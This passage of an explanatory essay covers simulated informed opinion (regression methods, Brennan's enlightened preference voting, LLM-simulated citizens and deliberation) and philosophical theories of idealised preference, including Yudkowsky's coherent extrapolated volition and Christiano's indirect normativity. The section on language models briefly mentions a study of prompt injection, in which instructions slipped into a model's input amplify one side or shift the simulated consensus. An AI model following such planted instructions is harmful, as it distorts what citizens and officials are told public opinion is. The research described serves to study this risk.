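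Most researchers measure knowledge with a short quiz. In *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*, a post on his blog Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan gives the example of asking how many senators each state has. Bartels instead used interviewers' ratings of how well informed each respondent seemed.

The researchers then fit a model that relates opinion to knowledge and personal characteristics. With one characteristic, its simplest form is

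chance that person i supports the policy = a + bKᵢ + cXᵢ + dKᵢXᵢ.

Here Kᵢ is the person's knowledge, from 0 to 1, and Xᵢ is the characteristic, for example 0 for members of group A and 1 for members of group B. The number b is the effect of knowledge in group A, and c is the difference between the groups among people who know nothing. With the last term, called an interaction, the effect of knowledge can differ between the groups. Caplan suggests, for instance, that knowledge might make rich people more favourable to markets and poor people more favourable to government. A real model has many characteristics, each with its own c and d, and usually includes a step that keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

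Finally, the researchers set everyone's knowledge to 1, leave their other characteristics alone, and average the predictions:

simulated informed opinion = average over all respondents of [a + b + (c + d)Xᵢ].

Suppose a region is considering a tax to restore a marsh, and a survey finds the following:

| | Share of population | Share who are informed | Support among the uninformed | Support among the informed |
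|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Group B | 40% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Uninformed members of group A make up 48% of the population and informed members 12%. Group B has 20% of each kind. Observed support is therefore

(0.48 × 30%) + (0.12 × 50%) + (0.20 × 60%) + (0.20 × 40%) = 40.4%.

The model fits these figures exactly with a = 0.30, b = 0.20, c = 0.30 and d = −0.40. When knowledge is 1, it predicts 50% support in group A and 40% in group B, so simulated informed opinion is

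(0.60 × 50%) + (0.40 × 40%) = 46%.

Counting only the informed respondents puts support at (0.12 × 50% + 0.20 × 40%) ÷ 0.32 = 43.75%. This is lower than the simulated figure because it gives group B extra influence. Group B's members are more likely to know about the issue, so they make up 62.5% of informed people but only 40% of the population. The simulation uses informed people's views to estimate what others in their group would think if they were informed, then weights each group by its share of the population.

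The difference can change a decision. If informed support for the tax were 65% in group A and 35% in group B, only 46.25% of informed respondents would favour it, but support in simulated informed opinion would be 53%.

### What the estimates found

Bartels used the six presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 to test two reasons for thinking that voters' ignorance does little harm. Voters may use shortcuts, such as a candidate's party, to vote as they would if fully informed, or their mistakes may cancel out. He found that neither was fully true. The average voter's chance of choosing a given candidate differed by about 10 percentage points from the estimate for a fully informed voter with the same characteristics. Many of these differences cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbents still did almost 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democrats almost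 2 points better.

Bartels later restated the individual result in *The Irrational Electorate*, an article in The Wilson Quarterly. Voters' actual choices fell about halfway between those they would have made with full information and those they would have made by tossing a coin. For example, if someone would have a 70% chance of voting for a candidate when fully informed, the halfway point between that and a coin toss is 60%.

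The political scientists Richard Lau and David Redlawsk judged votes in the same elections by a less demanding standard. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy positions and opinions of the candidates' performance as given, and asked whether the voter had chosen the candidate who matched them best. About 70% had. Someone who opposed a tax because of a factual mistake could pass this test by voting for a candidate who also opposed it. Bartels's method is meant to estimate whether she would still oppose the tax if she knew more.

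Althaus analysed more than forty policy attitudes in American surveys from 1988 and 1992 and found that opinion surveys often misrepresent the mix of views in society, both because people know little on average and because some groups know much more than others. Caplan writes in his post that simulated informed opinion in this literature is generally more liberal on social questions and more conservative on economic ones than actual opinion. He says this suits his own libertarian politics.

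Caplan made a similar estimate about economics in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), using a survey that asked economists and the general public the same questions. He estimated what the public would think if people had an economist's training but kept their own incomes, jobs and political views. Differences in those three traits accounted for only a small part of the gap between the two groups' answers, so he attributed most of it to what economists know. But Lusk's worry about experts applies too, since people who find markets appealing may be more likely to study economics.

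A quiz about government may also be a poor measure of what someone knows about a particular policy. In *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences* (2001), the political scientist Martin Gilens gave randomly chosen respondents specific facts, such as how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid, and compared their opinions with those of respondents who weren't given them. The facts changed opinions, most of all among people who already had the most general political knowledge. Someone who knows how many senators each state has can still greatly overestimate spending on foreign aid, and setting her quiz score to its maximum wouldn't correct that mistake.

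Gilens assigned the facts at random, so the two groups should have been alike in other ways. His results are therefore stronger evidence about those particular facts than a comparison of informed and uninformed people would be. Specific facts don't always change people's views, though. In experiments by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler (2010), corrections sometimes left political misperceptions in place.

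### Do informed people differ only in what they know?

The method assumes that if uninformed people learned more, they would answer like informed people with the same recorded characteristics. If informed people also differ from uninformed people in ways the survey didn't record, the estimated effect of knowledge includes the effects of those differences.

In the marsh example, informed members of group A are 20 points more likely than uninformed members to support the tax. Suppose that many of them learned about marshes because they already loved birds, and that information alone would raise support among the others by only 5 points, to 35%. If the assumption still holds for group B, support in a fully informed population would be

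(0.48 × 35%) + (0.12 × 50%) + (0.40 × 40%) = 38.8%.

The simulation gave 46%, compared with 40.4% support in the survey. Learning more would reduce support, so the simulation would have got even the direction of the change wrong. Nothing in the original table could reveal the error.

Caplan illustrates the same problem with people who know a lot about reptiles. They buy more reptiles than other people do, probably because their interest led them both to learn about the animals and to buy them. He thinks this happens less in politics, since few people study international trade for fun. But he allows that people who follow politics closely might support public television because it shows programmes they like. Environmental policy seems more vulnerable to the problem than trade, because many people enjoy birdwatching or fishing and learn about nature as a result.

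Adding characteristics to the model helps only if they include the ones that matter, and some may make the estimate worse. For example, researchers often hold party loyalty constant. If learning about politics would lead someone to change parties, such a model leaves out part of the effect of knowledge on her opinions.

A more complicated model can also appear to show an effect where there is none. Researchers can check for this by replacing knowledge with something that should have little to do with voting, such as the number of adults in a household. In American election surveys from 1992 to 2008, this substitution significantly improved the model's fit to presidential votes in three of the five elections. A better fit is therefore weak evidence that knowledge caused the difference. Informed people may also have different personalities or basic values, which learning the facts tested in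 a quiz wouldn't change.

Bartels later gave up the idea that informed people's views show what others would want if they knew more. He said in *Response to Will Wilkinson* (2010), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, that studies of informed voters had "cured" him of it. His own analysis suggested that affluent voters were, if anything, more likely than poor voters to judge governments short-sightedly by recent events. He had also found that people who paid more attention to politics were sometimes more likely to deny facts they didn't like. If knowledge helps people defend their party's mistakes, setting everyone's knowledge to the maximum could spread those mistakes.

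Even if unrecorded differences caused no error, and a model correctly predicted what people would say if they followed politics as closely as the best-informed respondents do, those answers could still be a poor guide to what would serve them. People might have learned more political arguments without becoming better at judging them. In *The Impact of Information Effects*, a chapter of his 2003 book, Althaus draws on the political theorist Jane Mansbridge to define people's interests as what they would want if fully informed, but a high score on a political quiz falls far short of full information.

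Question wording creates another difficulty. In *Is “Popular Rule” Possible?*, Bartels (2003) described American surveys from the mid-1980s in which only 20–25% of respondents said the government spent too little on "welfare", while 63–65% said it spent too little on "assistance to the poor". Models fitted to the two versions could give different estimates of informed opinion about the same programmes. More knowledge might reduce such differences, but it doesn't always. When Virginia Sapiro asked people to rate the two sides of the abortion debate, both more and less informed respondents rated "pro-life" and "pro-choice" people more warmly than "opponents" and "supporters" of abortion.

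### Comparing estimates with actual deliberation

Researchers can check the method by briefing people and seeing whether their opinions change as the model predicts. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, compared the regression estimates with the results of Deliberative Polling for the same respondents. The two methods gave broadly similar results. In both, political awareness had a strong effect on individual opinions, but many of the changes cancelled out, so overall opinion usually moved only modestly. It shifted substantially on a significant minority of issues.

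Agreement between the regression and a Deliberative Poll is the best evidence for the regression method, because the two are open to different errors. The regression's estimate of the effect of knowledge may partly reflect differences in personality or interests, while a Deliberative Poll may change people's values as well as their beliefs. If both show the same large shift in opinion, neither problem alone is likely to explain it.

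Agreement between the simulation and deliberation is less informative when overall opinion barely moves. Suppose that support for a policy goes from 52% to 53% in the simulation and from 52% to 51% after deliberation. The estimates are only two points apart, but one shows a rise and the other a fall. Issues on which at least one method shows a large change are a harder test.

Broad agreement about totals also doesn't show that the model can predict changes within each group. In the marsh example, the model predicts that learning more would raise support by 20 points among uninformed members of group A and lower it by 20 points among uninformed members of group B, for an overall rise of only 5.6 points. A Deliberative Poll could produce the same total if support rose slightly in both groups, and the region would then have misunderstood why either group might object.

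### Letting the estimate decide elections

Jason Brennan proposes using simulated informed opinion to decide elections, which he calls "enlightened preference voting". Every citizen could vote, and voters would also answer a quiz on basic political facts and give information such as their age, sex, race and income. Officials would use the anonymous results to estimate how the same population would have voted if everyone had a perfect score, and the candidate or policy favored in this estimate would win. Outside researchers could repeat the calculation from the published data.

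Brennan's system partly answers the objection that knowledgeable voters don't resemble the population, because the simulation weights each group by its size. But it can adjust only for characteristics that someone has thought to record, so it doesn't remove Estlund's worry that educated people may share a bias no one has identified.

The choice of model could also decide the result. In the version of the marsh example where informed support is 65% in group A and 35% in group B, a model that includes group membership predicts 53% support and the tax passes, while a model that leaves it out predicts the average among informed people, 46.25%, and the tax fails. Both models use the same ballots and quiz. Publishing the data would let researchers see that the results differ, but they would still have to choose between the models, and campaigns would know which one helped them.

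Sampling also makes the estimate less certain. In a random survey of 1,000 people from this region, only about 120 would be informed members of group A, and their answers would have to represent 60% of the population. The 95% margin of error around the 53% estimate would be about 6 percentage points, roughly twice the margin for observed support. A full election would nearly eliminate sampling error but would not correct errors in the model's assumptions.

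The system would also make some votes count much more than others. In the marsh example, an informed vote in group A counts five times as much as an ordinary vote, because 12% of the population stands in for 60%. An informed vote in group B counts twice as much as an ordinary vote. If an uninformed resident changes her vote, the estimate doesn't change. She affects it only by adding one to the size of her group.

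With a graded quiz, a vote could count against the candidate the voter chose. Suppose that a third of voters score 0, a third score ½ and a third score 1, and that the model fits a straight line between knowledge and support. Each vote from the lowest third then counts as minus half a vote, and each vote from the highest third counts as two and a half, because strong support among people who know little makes knowledge appear to reduce support. Someone who expected to do badly on the quiz would do better to vote for the candidate she opposed. Officials could avoid this by using a different kind of model, but voters would have to trust a calculation that few of them could check.

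Brennan would accept unequal influence if the results were better. By contrast, Bartels wrote in his reply to Wilkinson that governments should respond equally to citizens even when this leads to somewhat worse policies, because doing so shows respect for their equal dignity and worth. He also doubts that informed people's views reveal what others would want, so he would have two reasons to reject Brennan's system.

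### Asking language models instead

Large language models offer another way to predict informed opinion. A researcher can describe a person to a model and ask how that person would answer a survey question, perhaps after reading a briefing or taking part in a simulated discussion. In principle, the model could predict the effects of specific facts even if no survey had measured those effects. Researchers have to test separately whether the model can predict people's present opinions and whether it can predict how information would change those opinions.

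Gudiño-Rosero's thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to examine whether "digital twins", models adapted to individual citizens, can predict what those citizens currently think of policy proposals they haven't yet evaluated. A perfect twin of an uninformed person would repeat her mistakes, which would help someone forecasting a referendum but wouldn't show what she would want after a briefing. The thesis also studies prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text given to a model, for example to amplify one side or change the consensus. A regression on survey answers isn't open to this attack because it doesn't take text as input.

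Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested how well six language models could predict both present opinions and changes in opinion. They first created 640 fictional South Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and asked the models to answer eight policy questions from national surveys as these people would. The main model, GPT-6-sol, was off by an average of 31 percentage points when given full descriptions of the people. A prediction of an even split on every question would have been off by only about 9 points, because the real respondents were fairly evenly divided on most questions.

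The model also made people within each group too similar. On the original questionnaire, two fictional people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46–47% of the time, compared with 4–8% for two real respondents. When the surveys showed that one demographic group favoured a position more than another group did, the model got the direction right in only 49 of 110 comparisons. Simulated informed opinion depends on how knowledge affects different groups, so such errors would make it hard to adjust a model's predictions to the population.

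Jang and colleagues then had the fictional people discuss the questions in groups of six. Between 35% and 50% changed their positions over three rounds. But when the researchers repeated the exercise without letting participants see one another's arguments, the groups ended with nearly the same average division of opinion in five of the six models. On six of the seven questions tested, groups that started unanimously for a position also ended close to groups that started unanimously against it. Many of the changes apparently came from the models' own tendencies rather than from deliberation, so a researcher who treated the final positions as informed public opinion might be measuring those tendencies instead.

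The most direct comparison of simulated and real participants used a 2017 Deliberative Poll about two South Korean nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built simulated participants from the first survey answers of 498 respondents. Even with these answers, the simulation didn't reproduce the real panel's starting opinions or how they changed in later surveys. Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated discussions to find arguments and perspectives, which doesn't require the models to represent the public accurately.

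*Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) describes another test, based on the America in One Room weekend. A model receives 13 facts about each participant, including party, age, income and housing, and answers the survey questions once without the briefing material and once with it. It doesn't see its first answers when it gives the second. The researchers compare the change in its answers with the change in the real participants' answers.

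It is important to test whether a model predicts the change in opinion, because it can match the final result by accident. Suppose a briefing raises support among real participants from 40% to 55%. A model that predicts 55% both before and after matches the final result but misses the effect of the briefing. A second model that predicts a rise from 60% to 75% gets the 15-point change right, though both levels are wrong. An official could perhaps add that change to an ordinary survey result, if the model had also predicted changes correctly on other issues.

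Real people can also talk to a chatbot about an issue before answering. *DeliberationBench* (2026) covers 4,088 such conversations. The changes in people's opinions correlated with those in Deliberative Polls, so the two kinds of preparation tended to move average opinion in similar directions. But people's views became more spread out after the conversations, whereas deliberation can bring divided groups closer together. An average that matches a Deliberative Poll could therefore hide growing disagreement, which matters if a policy needs support from both sides.

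## What people would want under ideal conditions

A regression can estimate what informed people would say, and a Deliberative Poll can record what some of them do say, but neither method is a reason to give those answers more weight than the ones people give now. Philosophers have tried to justify the extra weight by appealing to idealised preferences, meaning what a person would want under ideal conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. Most of these philosophers were trying to explain what makes a life go well for the person living it, and only some had public decisions in mind.

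### From mistaken beliefs to ideal conditions

In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a man who wants gin reaches for a bottle that he thinks contains it. The bottle contains petrol. He wants to drink what is in it, but only because he is wrong about what that is. The general argument runs as follows:

1. People want many things only as means to something else. The man wants what is in the bottle because he wants gin.
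2. A false belief can make someone want a thing that won't serve that purpose.
3. Giving her the thing then doesn't give her what she was after.
4. So anyone trying to help her should go by what she would want without the false belief.

Few people would dispute this in the petrol case. The resident who underestimated the restoration project's chances of success made the same kind of mistake, and correcting it does not change her goals.

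Most theories of idealised preference go further. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, imagines someone who has no desire to eat pineapple but would love the taste. Knowing the taste would give her a new desire rather than correct a mistake about how to satisfy an existing one. Even so, pineapple would apparently be good for her, and what she would want if she knew the taste seems a better guide than what she wants now.

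The philosopher Donald Hubin avoids this step by counting only what people already want for its own sake. On his approach, the woman already wanted pleasant tastes and just didn't know that pineapple has one. This works well for fruit, but it is less convincing for someone who would come to love marshes after living beside one for a year, because it isn't obvious which of her present wants the marsh would satisfy.

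Theories also differ in how much the ideal chooser must know. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how the requirements build up. If whatever I desire is good for me, then a drug I want is good for me even if I don't know about its long-term harm. I therefore need information about the drug, and perhaps about the alternatives, and I need to be able to understand it. To choose between two films, I may need to know how each would affect me, which I can learn only by watching them. With all the requirements added, the ideal chooser has full information about every life open to her, understands it, has experienced all those lives and reasons well about how to achieve her ends. Each addition is sensible, but together they describe someone very unlike any real person. Williams required only that the chooser have no false beliefs, and the philosopher David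 Lewis required only that she imagine the options accurately.

### Brandt, Harsanyi and Railton

The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed defining "good" as what it is rational to desire. As Velleman (1988) explains in *Brandt's Definition of “Good”*, a desire is rational if the person would have it after "cognitive psychotherapy". In this process she repeatedly and vividly calls to mind every fact from the accepted science of her day, publicly available evidence and logic that could affect her desires, without being told what she ought to value.

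Suppose a man's parents taught him that marsh air causes disease. He now knows that it doesn't, but he still hates marshes. Brandt would have him go over the facts again and again. The dislike was irrational if it fades, but otherwise it counts, however strange it seems to others. Because Brandt relies on the science of the day, a man in 1800 could pass the same test while still believing in bad air. Loeb (1995) objects that this makes what is good for someone depend implausibly on when she lives.

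The economist John Harsanyi wanted social policy to satisfy people's "true" preferences. In the definition that Egonsson (2006) quotes, these are the preferences a person would have if she

- had all the relevant factual information,
- always reasoned with the greatest possible care, and
- were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice.

The last condition matters in cases such as drug addiction, because an addict in withdrawal may know every relevant fact and still want the drug. Harsanyi also excluded antisocial preferences such as sadism and envy. This exclusion rests on a moral judgement, because a man might still want to hurt his neighbour however much he learned.

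Egonsson asks what point there is in satisfying a purely hypothetical preference. For example, a woman might be someone who would love opera if she had studied it for years, but taking her to one tonight would only bore her.

Peter Railton's theory handles this case better. He holds that a person's good is what she would want herself to want, or to pursue, if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and no errors of reasoning. The informed self advises the actual person rather than simply choosing what it would enjoy itself. In the opera case, it knows that the actual person would be bored, and might suggest a short concert or nothing at all. In Shemmer's example, an informed self who has tasted many wines wants an expensive bottle but doesn't want the actual person to buy one, because she wouldn't enjoy it enough to justify the price.

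Sobel notes that these theories have traditionally excluded some informed desires from a person's own good, partly to make room for deliberate self-sacrifice. A wish to protect a coast that one will never visit might not count, although the *Exxon Valdez* survey was designed to measure such wishes. An official who wants to use idealised preferences must decide whether to ask what would be good for people or what they would support, because the answers can differ.

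### Can anyone be fully informed?

*Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel 1994) and *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati 1995) argue that nobody could be in the position these theories describe. Sobel's example is a person trying to compare all their possible first kisses. After experiencing many of them, that person can't experience the next as someone who has never kissed anyone would.

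Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, explains why comparing lives is harder than comparing flavours. A person can try liquorice and peach ice cream without becoming someone else. But to fully appreciate a life of close attention to other people's feelings, or a life of ignoring them, she would have to be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could become both sorts of person might have no settled character from which to prefer one life.

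Defenders could try to give the adviser the experiences in two ways. Gwern discusses both in *Against utilitarianism*, an online reconstruction of Sobel's argument. The adviser could live each life in turn and remember them all, but the earlier lives would then affect how the adviser experiences the later ones. Or the adviser could forget each life before starting the next. Each life would then get a fresh judgement, but the judgements might conflict, and the theory would need a way to weigh them.

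The best reply is to weaken the information requirement. Norlin points out that the argument affects only theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory that requires her to know all she is capable of knowing would escape it. Murphy (1999) likewise suggests that a more modest information condition might avoid the objections. Gwern describes another reply, by Anton Tupa, who doubts that the adviser needs to feel what a life is like to assess it, since factual knowledge may be enough.

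This reply is strongest for ordinary public decisions. A town choosing between two park designs doesn't need anyone who has lived every possible life. But if the adviser doesn't have to know everything, someone has to decide how much the adviser should know, and that choice can affect the result. More information may also remove what made a person care. Murphy quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". A woman might treasure a last summer with her father because she will have no other, while an adviser who remembered a thousand such summers might not see why it was special.

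### An adviser who has become someone else

Rosati also questions why the actual person should listen to a fully informed adviser, even if one is possible. In Norlin's example, a man freely points out his friends' faults. His adviser must be able to feel for the friends to understand how much this hurts them. If the man himself lacks that capacity, the adviser's wish that he would stop may mean nothing to him. He is like someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary chocolate-loving version of himself would order chocolate pie. The worry concerns the main attraction of these theories, which Noggle describes in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* as the idea that the ends by which we judge a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

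Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that a person's ideals about what to become are already among her motives, so an adviser who takes them into account isn't imposing outside ideals on her. This answers Rosati if the blunt man wishes he were kinder, but not otherwise.

Shemmer illustrates the objection with a religious conversion. A man's informed self finds a faith that the evidence allows but doesn't require, and now wants the actual man to convert, though converting would be unreasonable from the actual man's point of view. Requiring the informed self to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, which the theory is supposed to define. Shemmer instead suggests that the informed self must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to someone whom the actual person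 has good reason to trust. This rules out advice that amounts to an imposition. Shemmer concludes, however, that even the best version of Railton's theory fails to match what we ordinarily mean by a person's well-being.

### Why change the preferences at all?

David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) raises another objection, that theories of idealised preference have no good reason to idealise. It makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. But if the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and you would have no reason to improve it. Similarly, Enoch argues, if people's attitudes determine what is good for them, their actual attitudes should do so. Theorists who improve those attitudes to get more accurate answers seem to assume that the right answers don't depend on the attitudes.

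Actual desires fit the theory but give bad answers, as in the petrol example, while idealised desires give better answers but seem to abandon the idea that desires make things good. Enoch allows that theorists can escape this dilemma by admitting that they are revising the ordinary idea of value instead of describing it, and many defenders of these theories have said they are doing this.

Sobel answers that a misinformed desire isn't fully a desire for the thing itself. Suppose a resident wants a restored marsh and pictures a neat pond with ducks, when the plan would produce mud and reeds. In one sense she wants the marsh, but she is attracted to something nobody is proposing to build. Informing her lets her respond to the actual plan, without assuming that the plan is good or bad. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers can clean the person's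 palate between flavours and vary the order without knowing in advance which flavour will win. Enoch was not persuaded, and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is convincing about accurate information. It doesn't support changes that don't improve a person's understanding of the options, such as making her kinder, so those changes need a different justification. Sobel accepts that an idealisation loses his argument's support to the extent that it can't accurately forecast what the options would be like.

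### The same facts in a different order

Economists face a related problem when they try to remove errors from people's choices. In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016) criticise the assumption that every person has an inner chooser with consistent preferences, which would show once errors were removed. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein had described a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is displayed first. Suppose a customer takes cake when cake is at the front and fruit when fruit is at the front. If he already knows how both taste and how many calories they contain, no false belief explains the difference, so correcting his beliefs won't show which one he "really" prefers.

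Even when new facts change a preference, the order in which someone learns them might matter. Suppose a resident's concern for wildlife starts at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and she will support restoring a marsh if it ends above 50. An accurate film about otters returning to a restored marsh moves her halfway from her current score to 100, and a visit to a farm that would lose its land moves her halfway from her current score to 0. She ends at 37.5 if she sees the film first and at 62.5 if she visits the farm first, so she supports the restoration only if she sees the film last.

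| Order | Start | After the first | After the second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, then farm | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | Oppose |
| Farm, then film | 50 | 25 | 62.5 | Support |

She learns the same facts correctly either way. Repeating the experiences, as Brandt recommends, wouldn't help. If she alternated between film and farm for long enough, her score would settle into a cycle of about 67 after each film and about 33 after each visit, so her preference would depend on which came last. Averaging the two results in the table doesn't give an answer either, because the average is 50, where she started.

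A defender can reply that the last experience is just more vivid, and that an ideal chooser would keep both equally in mind. But the theory still has to specify how vividly to present each one. Loeb bases an objection to Brandt on the way facts reach a person. The order could also have lasting effects. If the resident saw the film first, she might join a birdwatching club and, as a result, respond differently to the farmer. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers using a person's preferences to break such ties, and finds that this only raises the question of which of her preferences to use.

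This result is compatible with a more modest theory, on which a person has an idealised preference only if she would reach the same preference whatever the order. The man with the petrol would put the bottle down whatever the order. The theory also answers much of what Infante and colleagues say, since correcting a particular mistake doesn't require a complete set of hidden preferences. But idealised preferences may then give no guidance on the disputed questions where officials most want it.

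### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the idea to all of humanity. He asks what goal programmers should give a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they were wiser, and act on those wishes where they agree. He rejects giving it a list of moral principles, because the programmers might get the principles wrong and nobody could correct them later.

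Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for the box with the diamond his "volition", as distinct from his decision to ask for box A. Working out Fred's volition is easy here, since he needs only one fact. But if Fred were a hunter-gatherer deciding how to program an AI, he would need years of education, and different versions of him might write different programs.

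Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far such a prediction, or extrapolation, can be trusted:

- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the actual person. At a short distance he would readily agree, and at a long distance he wouldn't understand it at all.
- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far the person's wishes contradict themselves, as when he would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

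The AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. In another example, Fred says he wants to kill Steve because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. Yudkowsky leaves the desire to kill Steve out of Fred's volition because Fred himself wishes to be free of such desires. Sobel's argument about accurate information wouldn't justify leaving it out, since Fred may know exactly what Steve's death would be like.

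Finally, the AI would predict how people would develop by "growing up" together. Yudkowsky thinks that predicting what each person would decide alone would miss how people influence one another, including in ways that make them kinder. Deliberative democrats want discussion as well as information for a similar reason.

*Coherence* is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, where those wishes are clear and predictable and few people strongly disagree. Yudkowsky says that, unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but invented weights show how this could happen. If the majority's preference has a strength of 1, halved because it is muddled, it scores 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30. A clear minority preference with a strength of 5 scores 10 × 5 = 50.

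Under Yudkowsky's proposal, preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves would probably put a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying it. Later in the essay, he became less sure that the first version of the system should contain such rules. If changing the system itself required near-unanimity, people might never be able to improve it.

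Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the AI would leave options open and wait for people to decide. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, it should ask a programmer, suspend its work or shut down safely rather than guess. The extrapolated wishes of the resident who saw the film and the farm in different orders would therefore have no influence on the marsh either way, and the AI would leave the question to her. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining humanity's many possible "reflective equilibria", the settled views people might reach once their judgements and principles fit together, and acting on what has the most coherent support among them.

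Agreement might also be unjust. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 20% of people care about fairness and the other 80% don't, even after extrapolation. The majority could vote to exclude the minority or to permit torture. He calls this "a real possibility" but still refuses to write a bill of rights into the first version, because if he listed ten rights he would expect to get at least three wrong. He also would not start by giving everyone a separate wish. He argues that a collective process could later decide to do that, but a system that began with separate wishes could not become collective.

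His main safeguard against a bad extrapolation is a possible "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. This would let one person's existing preferences overrule everyone's idealised ones. The programmers could switch the system off but couldn't adjust the result to suit themselves. But he also sees a danger in giving present people a veto. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be horrified by interracial marriage and conclude that abolishing slavery was a mistake.

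*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wonders how a mathematical game will end. It is hard to see which of the hunter-gatherer's wishes would survive if he learned enough to share the scientist's interests. This is Rosati's problem of the changed self, applied to whole cultures. Yudkowsky recognises the problem by including a measure of distance, but he doesn't say exactly how much distance is too much.

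When people help each other, he thinks they should go no further than the other person would readily agree to, because our predictions are unreliable and we are too eager to run other people's lives. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a politician can't claim to be following Fred's volition. His proposal therefore doesn't support officials who overrule the public by appealing to what it would want under ideal conditions.

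### Defining a goal by a process of reflection

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered a more exact definition in *A Formalization of Indirect Normativity* (2012). "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a way to find out what is valuable instead of telling it directly. Christiano starts with a mathematical description of a particular person's mind. He imagines placing that person in a simulated environment with a powerful computer and plenty of time to think. At the end, the person writes down how good each possible outcome would be. The AI's goal is to maximise the rating the person would give.

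This process defines an answer even if nobody runs it, just as "the billionth digit of pi" defines a digit even if nobody calculates it. The AI would act on its best estimate of that answer. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that the person would want to keep a region wild and a 40% chance that she would want cities there. If doing what she would want scores 100 and doing the opposite scores 0, keeping the whole region wild has an expected score of 60 and building everywhere has an expected score of 40. If building in one corner would score 70 either way, the AI should do that. Under uncertainty, the AI would often choose actions that keep options open, without a separate rule requiring it.

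| | Yudkowsky | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Whose judgement | Everyone's | In the simplest version, one person's |
| How it improves | The AI predicts what people would become | The person chooses how to use the time and computing power |
| Disagreement | The AI acts on what coheres and leaves the rest open | Whoever takes part in the process has to resolve it |

Christiano's version avoids measuring coherence, which Yudkowsky never fully defines, but it gives enormous influence to whoever starts the process. That person could decide to consult others, but nothing forces her to. She might also change beyond recognition during so much reflection, so Shemmer's example of the religious convert raises a problem here too. Christiano doesn't consider the proposal an adequate way to control AI.

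### Should AI systems aim at preferences at all?

Both proposals assume that preferences, once improved enough, are the right target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll, Franklin and colleagues call this general approach "preferentist" and reject much of it. They argue that preferences leave out the content of people's values. A ranking can record that someone prefers one reply to another, but not that she found the rejected reply cruel or dishonest.

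Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that a single scale can represent everything people value. Suppose a resident can't decide between a marsh and a clinic. If she valued them exactly equally, making the marsh $10 cheaper would decide it. If she still can't choose, the two values may not be comparable on one scale, in which case any number an analyst assigns to them will be misleading. They add that a rational person need not maximise expected utility, the standard economic model of choice. The model also doesn't restrict which preferences are acceptable, so it can describe a consistent sadist as easily as a consistent nurse.

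One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. For example, a pupil may want a tutoring system to write her essay. A good tutor would refuse, and would know why without having to work out what the pupil would want if she were fully informed.

Someone who favours idealised preferences can accept part of this. Yudkowsky says that human psychology doesn't work by utility functions, and his concepts of muddle and spread are attempts to allow for that. The more serious reply is that negotiation brings back the question the theories were meant to answer. If the people negotiating a tutor's standards are badly informed, someone must decide whether to use the standards they actually agree on or those they would agree on if they knew more.

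Later work moves towards the second option. In *Resource-Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI systems approximate the agreements rational parties would reach, using quicker rules when working out the full agreement would take too much time or effort. Their proposal drops the single fully informed adviser but still relies on hypothetical conditions. The order in which the imagined parties heard the arguments might still affect what they agreed.

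### What a real jury can show

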